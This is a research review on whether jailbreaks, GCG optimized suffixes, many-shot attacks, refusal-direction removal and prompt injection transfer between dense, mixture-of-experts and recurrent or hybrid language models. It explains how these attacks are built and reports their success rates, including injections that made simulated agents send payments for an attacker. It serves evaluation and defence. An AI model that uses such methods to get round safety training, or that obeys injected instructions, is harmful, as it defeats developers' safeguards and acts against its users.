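# Transfer of jailbreaks and adversarial attacks across dense, sparse and recurrent language models

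## Dense, sparse and recurrent language models and the attacks tested on them

Jailbreaks and adversarial attacks are inputs that make a language model behave in ways its developer trained it to avoid. Researchers developed most of the known ones on dense transformers, which use all of their weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) and carry information between tokens by an operation called attention. Many current models use other designs. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Recurrent models, including state-space models (SSMs), replace attention with a fixed-size memory that summarizes the text so far. Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, and several are also MoE models.

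A team that has attack results for a dense transformer but is about to deploy an MoE, recurrent or hybrid model in its place needs to work out which results still hold. A low attack success rate on the old model may not predict a low rate on the new one, and a known weakness may or may not have disappeared with the component it depended on. The team needs to know what the new design changes, which part of a model each attack acts on, and what researchers who report a "transfer" moved from one model to another.

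### How each design handles a token

All of these models have the same basic structure. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer in turn adds something to it, producing a running sum called the residual stream. Some layers mix information between tokens, while the feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately. MoE designs change the feed-forward layers, and recurrent designs change the mixing layers.

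In a dense transformer the mixing layers are attention layers. At position t the layer computes a query vector q_t, scores it against a key vector k_i for every token up to that point, and outputs a weighted average of the matching value vectors v_i:

o_t = Σ_(i≤t) w_(t,i) v_i

The weight w_(t,i) is proportional to exp(q_t · k_i / √d), where d is the length of the key vectors, and the weights sum to one. The model therefore keeps keys and values for the whole text in a cache that grows with each token. A later token can reduce the weight on an earlier one, but the earlier token's entry stays in the cache.

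An MoE model has many small feed-forward networks, the experts, where a dense transformer has a single large one. A router picks k of them for each token:

y = Σ_(i in top k) g_i E_i(x)

Here x is the token's vector, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight on that output. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a linear router turns the residual activations into one score per expert, and the model keeps the four experts with the highest scores. A softmax then converts only those four scores into the weights g_i, which sum to one. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses the same scheme but keeps eight experts. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the MoE models in that series otherwise share the basic architecture of the dense ones.

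Experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer process each token separately, so a string appended to a request can affect the answer only through attention, as in a dense model. In each MoE layer, a router selects only some of the experts to process each token. The router's input is a residual stream that already carries context, so changing the wording early in the prompt can change which experts process later tokens. The attention layers can also differ from those in a dense model. In gpt-oss, every other attention layer covers a window of only 128 tokens.

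A recurrent layer does away with the growing cache. It carries a state h of fixed size and updates it at each token:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, and B_t determines how the new token enters it. The layer then computes its output from the state. Unrolling the formula shows that an earlier token i contributes A_t A_(t−1) … A_(i+1) B_i x_i to the state at position t. If one of those factors is close to zero, the state retains almost nothing of the token, and no later layer of the same kind can look it up again in the original text. The attack in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) targets this state, which a dense transformer does not have.

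*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the main update rules. Mamba-2, the SSM layer in several current hybrids, multiplies the whole state by a single number before adding the new token's contribution. RWKV-6, from a separate line of recurrent language models, gives each channel of the state its own decay rate. Gated DeltaNet also decays the state, but before writing a new value it removes some or all of what the state holds under the current token's key. In all three designs, the amount of forgetting depends on the input, so whoever writes the input has some influence over it. Falcon-Mamba, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is an SSM throughout, but it still has a residual stream, since each recurrent layer adds its output to the running sum as an attention layer does.

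Developers build hybrids because a fixed-size state saves memory but recalls exact details poorly. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues report in *Jamba* (2024) that their hybrid needs 4 GB of cache for a text of 256,000 tokens, while Mixtral, an attention-only MoE model with a similar number of parameters, needs 32 GB. Zamba, the predecessor of Zamba2, reuses a single attention block among many recurrent ones. NVIDIA's current family consists "predominantly of interleaved Mamba-2 and MoE layers", with a few attention layers (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the smallest model in detail. Alibaba developed its own hybrids, first Qwen3-Next and then Qwen3.5. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a Qwen3.5 model that is both hybrid and MoE.

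| Model | Layers that mix tokens | Experts used per token | Parameters used per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Attention, alternately full and 128-token window | 4 of 128 | 5.1 of 116.8 billion | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Attention | 8 of 128 | 22 of 235 billion | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Jamba, first release | 1 attention layer per 7 Mamba layers | 2 of 16, in every other layer | 12 of 52 billion | Lieber and colleagues |
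| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mostly Mamba-2, a few attention layers | 6 of 128, plus 2 that serve every token | 3.2 of 31.6 billion | NVIDIA |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 attention layer per 3 Gated DeltaNet layers | 8 of 256, plus 1 that serves every token | About 3 of 35 billion | *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* |

An attack that works through attention in a transformer may not work in a hybrid model, where the recurrent layers determine what attention looks up. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) showed hybrid models a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. Removing only the earliest recurrent layer, with every attention layer intact, cut accuracy to 5% or less. They then took the output of one recurrent block in Qwen3.5-9B from a prompt about one word and inserted it into a prompt about another. In 97 to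 99% of cases, the model answered the question from the first prompt.

However, when Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding block in Granite 4.0, an IBM hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, with the one from Qwen3.5, retrieval accuracy recovered to between 92 and 94% without retraining, even though the two models come from different developers and use different recurrent designs. The task is synthetic and involves no attack, so the result supports only the modest inference that layers with different update rules can learn to compute the same thing.

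### What each attack acts on

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The requirement of safety training matters more here than for mainstream chat models because some recurrent and hybrid models available to researchers have had none. Lieber and colleagues stated in a notice to users that this was true of the first Jamba release. A harmful answer from such a model is not a jailbreak because the model was never trained to refuse. Its attack success rate therefore cannot be compared with that of gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to refuse illicit requests and resist jailbreaks.

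Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, written by people or by other models. Others use an optimized suffix, a string that the attacker finds by automated search and appends to the request. The search often uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would change the output. A many-shot jailbreak is a long prompt that shows many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by the attacker's own request. In prompt injection, which is distinct from jailbreaking, the attacker places text in data the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make the model follow an instruction its user did not give. That instruction may look harmless, in which case refusal training does not apply.

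The refusal direction is a direction in a model's internal activations, not an input. Removing it makes the model refuse less, and amplifying it makes the model refuse more. Using it requires access to the model's internals, so it is a threat mainly to models with open weights. Researchers also use it to study why other attacks succeed.

The designs alone suggest some expectations. Written jailbreaks exploit what a model has learned about language and about refusing, and neither an expert layer nor a recurrent state obviously changes that. An optimized suffix is fitted to one set of weights and one tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), so almost any change of model might break it, even one that keeps the same architecture. Many-shot jailbreaks depend on the model using distant text, which is the known weak point of a fixed-size state. Wang and colleagues trained 72 small models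 with different shares of attention layers and found that recall improved markedly as the share rose, while general language modelling hardly changed. All of these designs have a residual stream in which researchers could look for a refusal direction, but whether the direction exists in each has to be tested.

### Transfer of an input and transfer of a method

People use "transfer" to mean either that an attack input works on another model or that an attack method does. Let a_S(x) be the attack input that a method builds for a request x using a source model S. Sending a_S(x) unchanged to a target model T tests whether the input transfers. The transfer rate is the share of attacked prompts for which a stated judge, human or automated, finds that the attack worked on T. Running the method again on T to build a new input, a_T(x), and sending that to T tests whether the method transfers.

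An attack's inputs can fail completely on a new model even when its method works there, and the two risks matter to different defenders. A company that serves a model only through an interface has reason to worry about inputs built on other models, because outsiders cannot compute gradients on its weights, though they may still run a search that needs only the model's answers. A company that publishes its weights has to assume that attackers will rerun the method on them, so a transfer rate near zero gives it very little protection.

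The distinction is small or absent for some attacks. A many-shot jailbreak isn't tailored to a particular model's weights, so the same prompt can be used on any model with a long enough context, and rerunning the method involves little more than adjusting the number of examples. With the refusal direction, only the method can transfer, because the direction is a vector in one model's activation space. Even the size of that space differs between models. The residual stream has 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss, 2,688 in Nemotron 3 Nano and 2,048 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

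### From image classifiers to commercial chatbots

Research on transfer began with image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could cause the same kind of error in a second network trained on a different part of the data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tested transfer between models built with different machine-learning techniques and reported attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, carried out without access to their internals.

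The closest precedent for this question came in 2021, when vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, began to compete with convolutional networks, which pass small local filters over it. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) selected 1,000 images that both classifiers in a pair labelled correctly, built adversarial versions on one classifier, and tested them on the other. They tried three attacks for each pair and kept the highest rate. On their three image collections, adversarial images built on a large convolutional network fooled a large vision transformer in 5.7%, 15.5% and 11.8% of cases. In the opposite direction the rates were 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3%, so a single transfer rate for the pair would have hidden the large difference between directions.

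Mahmood and colleagues also ran their attacks directly on the vision transformers. Two of the six attacks left no image correctly classified, and two more left fewer than 6%. The attack methods therefore transferred almost perfectly, although the adversarial inputs had transferred badly. A defence that combined both kinds of network held up well against attackers without access to the weights but failed against an attack that used the gradients of both.

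The evidence at the time was mixed on whether the architecture was responsible for the low rates. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also found that adversarial images transfer well between models with similar structures. But in Mahmood and colleagues' own data, adversarial images transferred between two convolutional networks of the same type only 25 to 28% of the time on ImageNet, the largest of the collections.

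Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, attributed the low transfer rates reported earlier between vision transformers and convolutional networks to the attacks. Standard attacks used only the output of a vision transformer's final layer and ignored earlier layers, and their transfer got worse as the source model grew from 5 million to 86 million parameters. When the attack was adapted to use all the layers, transfer rose substantially, including to convolutional networks. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different modification, tested on eight vision transformers and seven convolutional networks. The early rates were accurate for the attacks used, but they underestimated how much vulnerability the two architectures shared. Low transfer rates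 between language models today may be underestimates for the same reason.

Text proved harder to attack automatically than images because a token, unlike a pixel, can only be replaced whole. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, overcame this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They optimized suffixes on two small open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests not used in the search.

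With no attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. The better of two suffixes built on Vicuna alone raised both to about 34%. Zou and colleagues' better-known figures are higher because they count a request as broken if any one of several suffixes worked on it. By that measure, GPT-3.5 reached 86.6% and GPT-4 46.9% in their results table, though their text gives 87.9% and 53.6%. Google's PaLM-2 reached 66%, with eight sampled answers allowed per attempt, and Anthropic's Claude 2 reached 2.1%. They also found that transfer peaked partway through the search and then declined, which suggests that a suffix can fit its source models too closely to work on others.

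*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later found that GCG suffixes transferred inconsistently across 13 open models and failed to transfer even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The paper did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5.

The 2023 results provide little evidence about how differences in architecture affect transfer. Zou and colleagues reported transfer to models with distinct architectures, but the open models they tested, including Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2, are all dense transformers that differ only in detail, and the developers of the commercial models had not published their designs. Zou and colleagues also gave another possible explanation for the high success rates on the GPT models, which is that Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Models with different architectures have since come to share training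 text in this way. For example, part of the pretraining data for NVIDIA's hybrid Nemotron 3 Nano came from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which are transformers.

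## Setting up a comparison that isolates architecture

When an attack built on a dense transformer fails on a recurrent model, architecture is only one possible cause. Meade and colleagues' suffixes failed to transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. To attribute a failure to the new architecture, an evaluator also needs to test the attack on a dense transformer that differs from the source model in the same ways as the recurrent model, apart from architecture. The difference between the transfer rates on the two targets then estimates the effect of architecture, and its accuracy depends on how closely the targets match in other respects.

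### Calculating the transfer rate

Suppose an evaluator has N harmful requests and builds an attack input for each one on the source model. For request i, let s_i be 1 if the input works on the source and 0 if it doesn't. Let t_i record the same for the unchanged input on the target, and let b_i be 1 if the target answers the plain request with no attack at all. The transfer rate then has three common variants:

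Rate over all prompts = Σ t_i / N

Rate over source successes = Σ s_i t_i / Σ s_i

Net rate = Σ s_i (t_i − b_i) / Σ s_i

The rate over all prompts estimates the success rate a defender would face if an attacker sent every input without checking it first. The rate over source successes measures how often an attack that works on the source model also works on the target. The net rate subtracts the compliance that the target would have shown without the attack.

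Here is an invented example. Out of 200 requests, the attack works on the source for 100. Of those 100 inputs, 25 also work on the target, and none of the other 100 do. The rate over all prompts is 25/200, or 12.5%, and the rate over source successes is 25/100, or 25%. Two papers could report the same experiment with figures that differ by a factor of two. The 25% is also uncertain. For a share p of n cases, the Wilson 95% interval is

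(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 25 of 100, it runs from about 17.5% to 34.3%.

Suppose the target answers 10 of those 100 requests without any attack. The net rate is then 25% − 10%, or 15 percentage points. If those 10 requests are all among the 25, the attack succeeded on 15 of the 90 requests that the target would otherwise have refused, which is 16.7%, with an interval from about 10% to 26%. The 16.7% figure best fits the definition of a jailbreak because it excludes requests the target would have answered anyway.

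The comparison model adds its own uncertainty. Suppose 35 of the same 100 inputs succeed on a matched dense transformer. If the evaluator treats the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the gap may not reflect an effect of architecture. Since both models received the same inputs, a paired analysis of only the inputs on which their results differ will often be more precise.

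The transfer rate over source successes can be misleading when the source model also changes, because the rate is then computed over a different set of requests for each source. If attacks on one source succeed only for the 20 easiest requests and attacks on another succeed for 180, the first source's attacks may transfer at a higher rate simply because those requests are easy.

The number of attempts per request also has to match. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and 392 attempts, that is 98%. They chose 392 because Huang and colleagues had compared the best of 392 responses per request for their own method with a single response for GCG, reporting success rates of 89% and 31% on a Llama 2 model.

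Sending plain requests repeatedly can also raise the baseline success rate. In an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of 160 plain requests when each was sent once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a high sampling temperature (a setting that makes outputs more random), and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' evaluation reached 88%, though that evaluation used a different judge. Some of the requests were harmless, which inflates all of these success rates. Allowing several tries on a hybrid model but only one on a dense model could create an apparent difference between architectures.

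### What changes along with architecture

Shared training text may account for some transfer, as Zou and colleagues suggested for Vicuna and the GPT models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that jailbreaks built on a model transferred better after it was trained on another model's answers, even when those answers were only to harmless requests. A comparison could therefore make architecture seem irrelevant if the recurrent model learned from a transformer's outputs, or make recurrence seem protective if the recurrent model's training data was unrelated.

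Two models can differ in their safety training, both in how many harmful requests they saw and in the method used to teach them to refuse. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) identifies the safety coverage of the training data as a key factor in the safety of small distilled models. If a developer's first hybrid has had less safety training than its established transformer, the hybrid will look weaker for a reason unrelated to its recurrent layers.

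Because an MoE model uses only some of its parameters for each token, no dense model is an obvious match for its size. An evaluator could compare Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with dense models of 3 billion parameters (its active count) and 35 billion (its total). This would at least show whether the MoE result falls outside the range that size alone could explain.

**Tokenizer and chat template.** A target with a different tokenizer may split an optimized suffix into different tokens, which can make the attack fail. Attacks written in ordinary prose should be less affected. Changing the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, can have the opposite effect. A model that learned to refuse inside one template may refuse less when the evaluator uses another, which would look like a vulnerability of the new architecture.

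The effect of capability on robustness depends on the attack. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* found that stronger reasoning and long-context ability made small models more robust against simple attacks but more vulnerable to sophisticated ones that rely on a chain of logic. A weak recurrent model may therefore appear safe because it can't follow the attack.

Capability is also the hardest of these to control, because the architecture can change it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, converted transformers into hybrids and found the same link between attention layers and recall that Wang, Zhu and colleagues had found in small models. Commonsense scores held up even with only one attention layer left. On RULER, a long-text test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 0.87 to 0.54 when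 a quarter of its attention layers were kept, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell only from 0.94 to 0.86.

Two models with equal scores on short questions can differ greatly in recall. Whether to adjust for that difference depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If a many-shot jailbreak fails on a hybrid because the model can't retrieve the examples, the architecture is blocking the attack by weakening recall, and adjusting for recall would hide that effect. But an evaluator who wants to know whether safety training works better in the hybrid needs models with similar recall.

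### Four designs and what each can prove

| Design | What stays the same | What still differs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the same data | Text, tokenizer, approximate size | Depth, training settings, chance differences between runs | Effects on behaviour learned in pretraining |
| Dense and MoE members of one family | Developer, tokenizer, attention layers, most of the data | Size, and possibly safety training | Effects of expert layers within that family |
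| A transformer converted into a hybrid | Ancestry, tokenizer, much of the original network | Whatever the retraining altered | The combined effect of new layers and retraining |
| Intervention on internal activations | Everything except the altered component | The altered state may never occur naturally | What a component does in one model |

The best-known pair with shared data is Mamba-2.8B, an SSM, and Pythia-2.8B, a dense transformer. Both were trained on The Pile, an open collection of text, with a context window of 2,048 tokens. The pair suits tests of recall, such as the memory attacks in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, but not jailbreaks, because neither model has been fine-tuned and so neither has learned to refuse. Researchers could give both models identical safety training and then attack them. This would come close to the ideal experiment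 at a small scale, though it would still compare only one training run of each architecture.

Dense and MoE members of one family, such as Qwen3, allow tests on models that do refuse. A difference within one family may come from that developer's training recipe, so the result needs repeating in another family. Training differences also complicate comparisons involving other kinds of sparsity. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* found that MiniCPM-S-1B had a 14% lower average attack success rate than its dense counterpart. MiniCPM-S-1B was trained with ProSparse, a procedure that makes many of a model's internal activations zero. The paper suggests that sparse activations filter out noise that jailbreaks exploit, but this remains a hypothesis. Because ProSparse was part of pretraining, the two models also differ in how they learned. The result does not carry over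 to MoE models, which get their sparsity from a router.

Intervening on activations gives the tightest control, because the evaluator changes one component and leaves the rest of the model alone. It can reveal why an attack works in one model, but it doesn't measure how often adversarial inputs transfer to another model.

### Converting a transformer into a hybrid

Conversion looks like the ideal comparison because it starts from a single model and replaces only the attention layers. It works because attention without its softmax is already a recurrent layer. If the exponential and the normalization are dropped from the attention formula, the output becomes

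o_t = (1/√d) Σ_(i≤t) (q_t · k_i) v_i = (1/√d) H_t q_t

where H_t = H_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ. The matrix H_t is a state of fixed size that adds each new token's key and value and never forgets anything. A converter can therefore reuse the transformer's query, key and value weights in the new layer.

This substitution performs badly without further training. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) added parameters that control how the state decays, as in Mamba. They started from two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3 8B, and replaced attention layers in steps, first keeping one in two and then one in four. They froze the feed-forward layers while training the new layers to imitate the original model (the teacher). They then gave the hybrid preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The whole process used about 20 billion tokens.

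In *Llamba* (2025), Bick, Katsch and colleagues replaced every attention layer in three Llama models with a Mamba-2 layer. They trained the new layers to reproduce how the teacher mixes information between tokens, then to match its internal activations. Finally, they copied over the feed-forward weights and trained the whole model to match the teacher's output probabilities. The training data came from educational web pages and a general instruction dataset. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 63.9% over eight benchmarks, slightly above its teacher's 61.9%, but it scored 52.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with the teacher's 60.4%. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) describes a more gradual route that converts attention first into linear attention and then into Mamba.

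It is unclear how much refusal training survives conversion. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal mainly in the feed-forward layers and the middle of the network, so freezing the feed-forward layers during conversion might preserve much of it. But *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), which converts another set of models, cautions that training on general web text may weaken the original model's instruction-following and alignment, and describes this as a shortcoming of all existing methods for distilling transformers into hybrids.

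Distillation can also weaken refusals when the architecture doesn't change. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation. On requests that a model should decline, one measure of refusal ranged from 25.9% to 33.0% before distillation and from 19.8% to 27.9% afterwards. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a sharper change in a Llama-3 8B model fine-tuned on answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for Meditron and 23 for the Llama model before fine-tuning.

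A before-and-after test therefore needs a third model, the original transformer put through the same training with its attention layers left in place. Comparing this model with the original shows the effect of the training, and comparing it with the hybrid shows the effect of the new layers. Researchers could also vary the number of attention layers, as Li and colleagues did for recall. If attack success rises or falls steadily with that number, chance differences in training become a less likely explanation.

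### The Alan Turing Institute's comparison of transformers and Mamba models

No published study appears to have run jailbreaks on a model before and after such a conversion. The closest is *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models, including one converted from a transformer, on four attacks that don't depend on refusal training.

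They compared the models in two ways. For a team that plans to train a model, they grouped models by training data and similar specifications. For a team that will deploy an existing one, they compared models by mathematical ability, as an example of a task the team might care about. The groups by training data were:

| Training data | Transformers | Models with Mamba layers |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 300 billion tokens | Pythia-2.8B and Transformer++ 2.7B | Mamba-2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B and a 2.7B hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention |
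| RefinedWeb, a web collection | Falcon-7B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
| Undisclosed Llama data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llamba-3B, converted from a Llama model |

The models within each group match closely in size and tokenizer, but not always in depth. In the first two groups, the Mamba models have 64 layers and the transformers have 32, while both models in the Llama group have 28.

All four attacks came from Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner. "ANSI escape" is meant to make a model output control codes that could disrupt a terminal or other software. "Divergence" uses requests to repeat a string endlessly, to test whether the model starts to output other data, possibly from its training set. "Latent injection" hides an instruction in a text to be translated, which makes it a prompt injection in the usual sense. "Package hallucination" uses requests for JavaScript code and succeeds if the code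 names a package that doesn't exist. The judges were simple checks, such as string matching or a lookup in the public register of packages.

#### The Bayesian model

Llewellyn and colleagues sent each prompt to each model 25 times because the outputs vary from run to run. They also had to account for the many near-copies among Garak's prompts, because a plain average gives a topic with twenty similar prompts twenty times the weight of a topic with one.

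Their model groups the n prompts for an attack into S clusters according to the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. It treats S as unknown, with a prior centred on about half the number of prompts. All prompts in cluster k share one success probability p_k, which starts with a uniform prior. If prompt i runs m_i times, the number of successes x_i follows

x_i ~ Binomial(m_i, p_k)

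and the success rate for the whole attack is the average over clusters:

p_a = (1/S) Σ p_k

In an invented example with ten prompts, eight are near-copies that succeed 90% of the time, and two unrelated prompts succeed 10% of the time. The plain average is 74%. If the near-copies count as one cluster and the other two prompts as one each, p_a is about 37%. The statistical model also averages over different plausible values of S and produces a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with 90% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

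To test whether clustering helps, Llewellyn and colleagues fitted the statistical model to part of the data from Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B and scored its predictions for the rest. Clustering improved predictions for all four attacks on both language models. The gain was largest for ANSI escape on Mamba, where the log predictive density (higher is better) rose from −567.3 to −96.8. For package hallucination, where the prompts overlap less, it rose from −87.6 to −56.9.

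#### Results for each attack

For ANSI escape, Mamba and Mamba-2 looked slightly more vulnerable than the other models trained on The Pile, but the credible intervals made the Mamba-2 result less conclusive. Falcon-Mamba was more vulnerable than Falcon-7B even after allowing for uncertainty.

The divergence attack showed the opposite pattern, with Transformers generally more vulnerable in all three groups, although Pythia was only marginally worse and Transformer++ was relatively robust. Llamba resisted the attack better than Llama-3.2-3B.

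The transformers were comparatively robust to latent injection and package hallucination, again except for Transformer++. The models with Mamba layers showed no other consistent pattern.

The comparison by mathematical ability applied the same clustering to five sets of test questions, from elementary to college level. Ability correlated only weakly with attack success. Among models of moderate ability, Llamba was substantially more robust to ANSI escape and divergence than the unconverted models, including the hybrid, but less robust to package hallucination. In this group, models with any Mamba-2 component were the most vulnerable to latent injection. Falcon-Mamba was the best at mathematics. Its robustness to most attacks was about average, but it was the least robust of all the models to ANSI escape.

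These results don't support a general ranking of the two architectures, since the direction of the difference depends on the attack. The divergence result has the best support because it recurs across models from different developers. Transformer++ and Pythia are both transformers trained on the same data, yet they differed on several attacks. Llewellyn and colleagues don't explain why, and whatever caused those differences could also cause a difference between one transformer and one Mamba model.

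The converted pair is also less well matched than it appears. Llewellyn and colleagues set out to compare base models, which have had no instruction training, and they list Llama-3.2-3B as the transformer. But Bick and colleagues distilled Llamba-3B first from the Instruct version of that model and then from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 Instruct model. Llamba's better resistance to divergence may therefore come from its instruction-trained teachers rather than its Mamba-2 layers. A fair test would have used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, preferably after the same additional training.

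### Signs of a faulty comparison

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) tested Mamba-130M, a small model that, like the first Jamba release, has had no safety training. Two standard judges, one that searches replies for refusal phrases and one that searches for compliance phrases, both gave a jailbreak detection rate of zero. Thapliyal describes this result as a protocol mismatch, not a meaningful comparison. A judge that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack would make the same model look almost completely vulnerable. Researchers can check for this problem by sending the plain requests first and confirming that the target refuses most of them.

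Scores near the bottom or top of a scale can hide a difference between models. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* scores its memory tests on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Before any attack, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.033 and Mamba-2.8B scored 0.242. Pythia was already close to guessing, so the fact that it didn't get worse is little evidence of whether attention protects memory. SmolLM3, a stronger transformer used as an additional comparison, scored 1.000 without an attack and at least 0.983 with each one. That is better evidence of robustness, but the questions may be so easy for SmolLM3 that moderate damage wouldn't show.

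A different error arises when an attack disrupts a model. The model may produce fragments or invented nonsense, which a weak judge will count as compliance because they contain no refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a judge marked replies as harmful even though they consisted only of special tokens. They also suggest that suffixes of meaningless characters may cause more of these errors than attacks in plain language. If recurrent models break down this way more often than transformers, they will look easier to jailbreak.

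The size of this error is easy to calculate. If a judge recognizes a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, then for a true success rate α the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 76% of successes (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags 16% of failures (the false positive rate, FPR). On the second, these rates are 90% and 30%. Equal overall accuracy therefore does not make the measured rates comparable. An evaluator can label a sample of replies from each target by hand, estimate the TPR and FPR for that target, and recover the true rate as (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

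## Testing whether optimized suffixes carry over

Researchers have partly tested whether optimized suffixes carry over from dense transformers to other designs. They have tried suffix-style attacks from a dense model on MoE models in the same family, and they have rerun the suffix search on an SSM.

### What the search minimizes

GCG relies on the observation that a model which begins its reply by agreeing will often go on to comply. For a request x and a candidate suffix z, the search calculates

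L_S(z) = −log P_S(y | x, z)

where y is a short agreeing opening and P_S is the probability that the source model S gives it. The search keeps replacing tokens in z with others that lower this loss. To get a suffix that works on many requests, it minimizes the sum of the losses over a set of them.

The loss depends on the source model alone. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10^90 possible values. The search can try only a tiny fraction of these, and it keeps whatever lowers the loss, including strings that work only because of accidents in one model's weights. A simple way to picture this is to split the loss on the source S and on a target T into two parts:

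L_S(z) = C(z) + e_S(z)

L_T(z) = C(z) + e_T(z)

C(z) is common to both models, and the e terms are specific to each. A search on S lowers C and e_S together, but only the reduction in C helps on T. If the three terms vary independently across suffixes and follow normal distributions, each unit of improvement on the source brings an expected improvement on the target of

ρ = Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(e_S))

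With ρ at 0.2, four fifths of the attacker's progress on the source model does not transfer to other models. This account is too simple to explain why Zou and colleagues saw transfer peak partway through the search and then decline. For transfer to decline, the later steps must make C worse while improving e_S by a larger amount.

The loss is also only a proxy for success, since a model can agree in its first sentence and refuse in its second.

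### From a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, come close to making the comparison a defender of an MoE model needs, although they studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They used AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent handling e-mail, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace messages. An injection succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action. AgentDojo checks this directly, for example by confirming whether a payment went out, so the success rates don't depend on a judge's reading of the reply.

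Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to place optimized tokens on both sides of a plain statement of the attacker's goal, so their results are for a prefix and suffix together. They optimized some injections for a single combination of user task and attacker goal, and others, which they call universal, for 18 combinations at once. The source model was Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 4 billion parameters. They then took the injections that had worked at least once on the source model and sent them unchanged to seven other models, using 20 combinations.

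| Model | Architecture | Success, single-task | Success, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | Dense | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MoE | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | MoE | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not stated | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Not stated | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Not stated | Below 2% | Below 2% |
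| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Below 2% | Below 2% |

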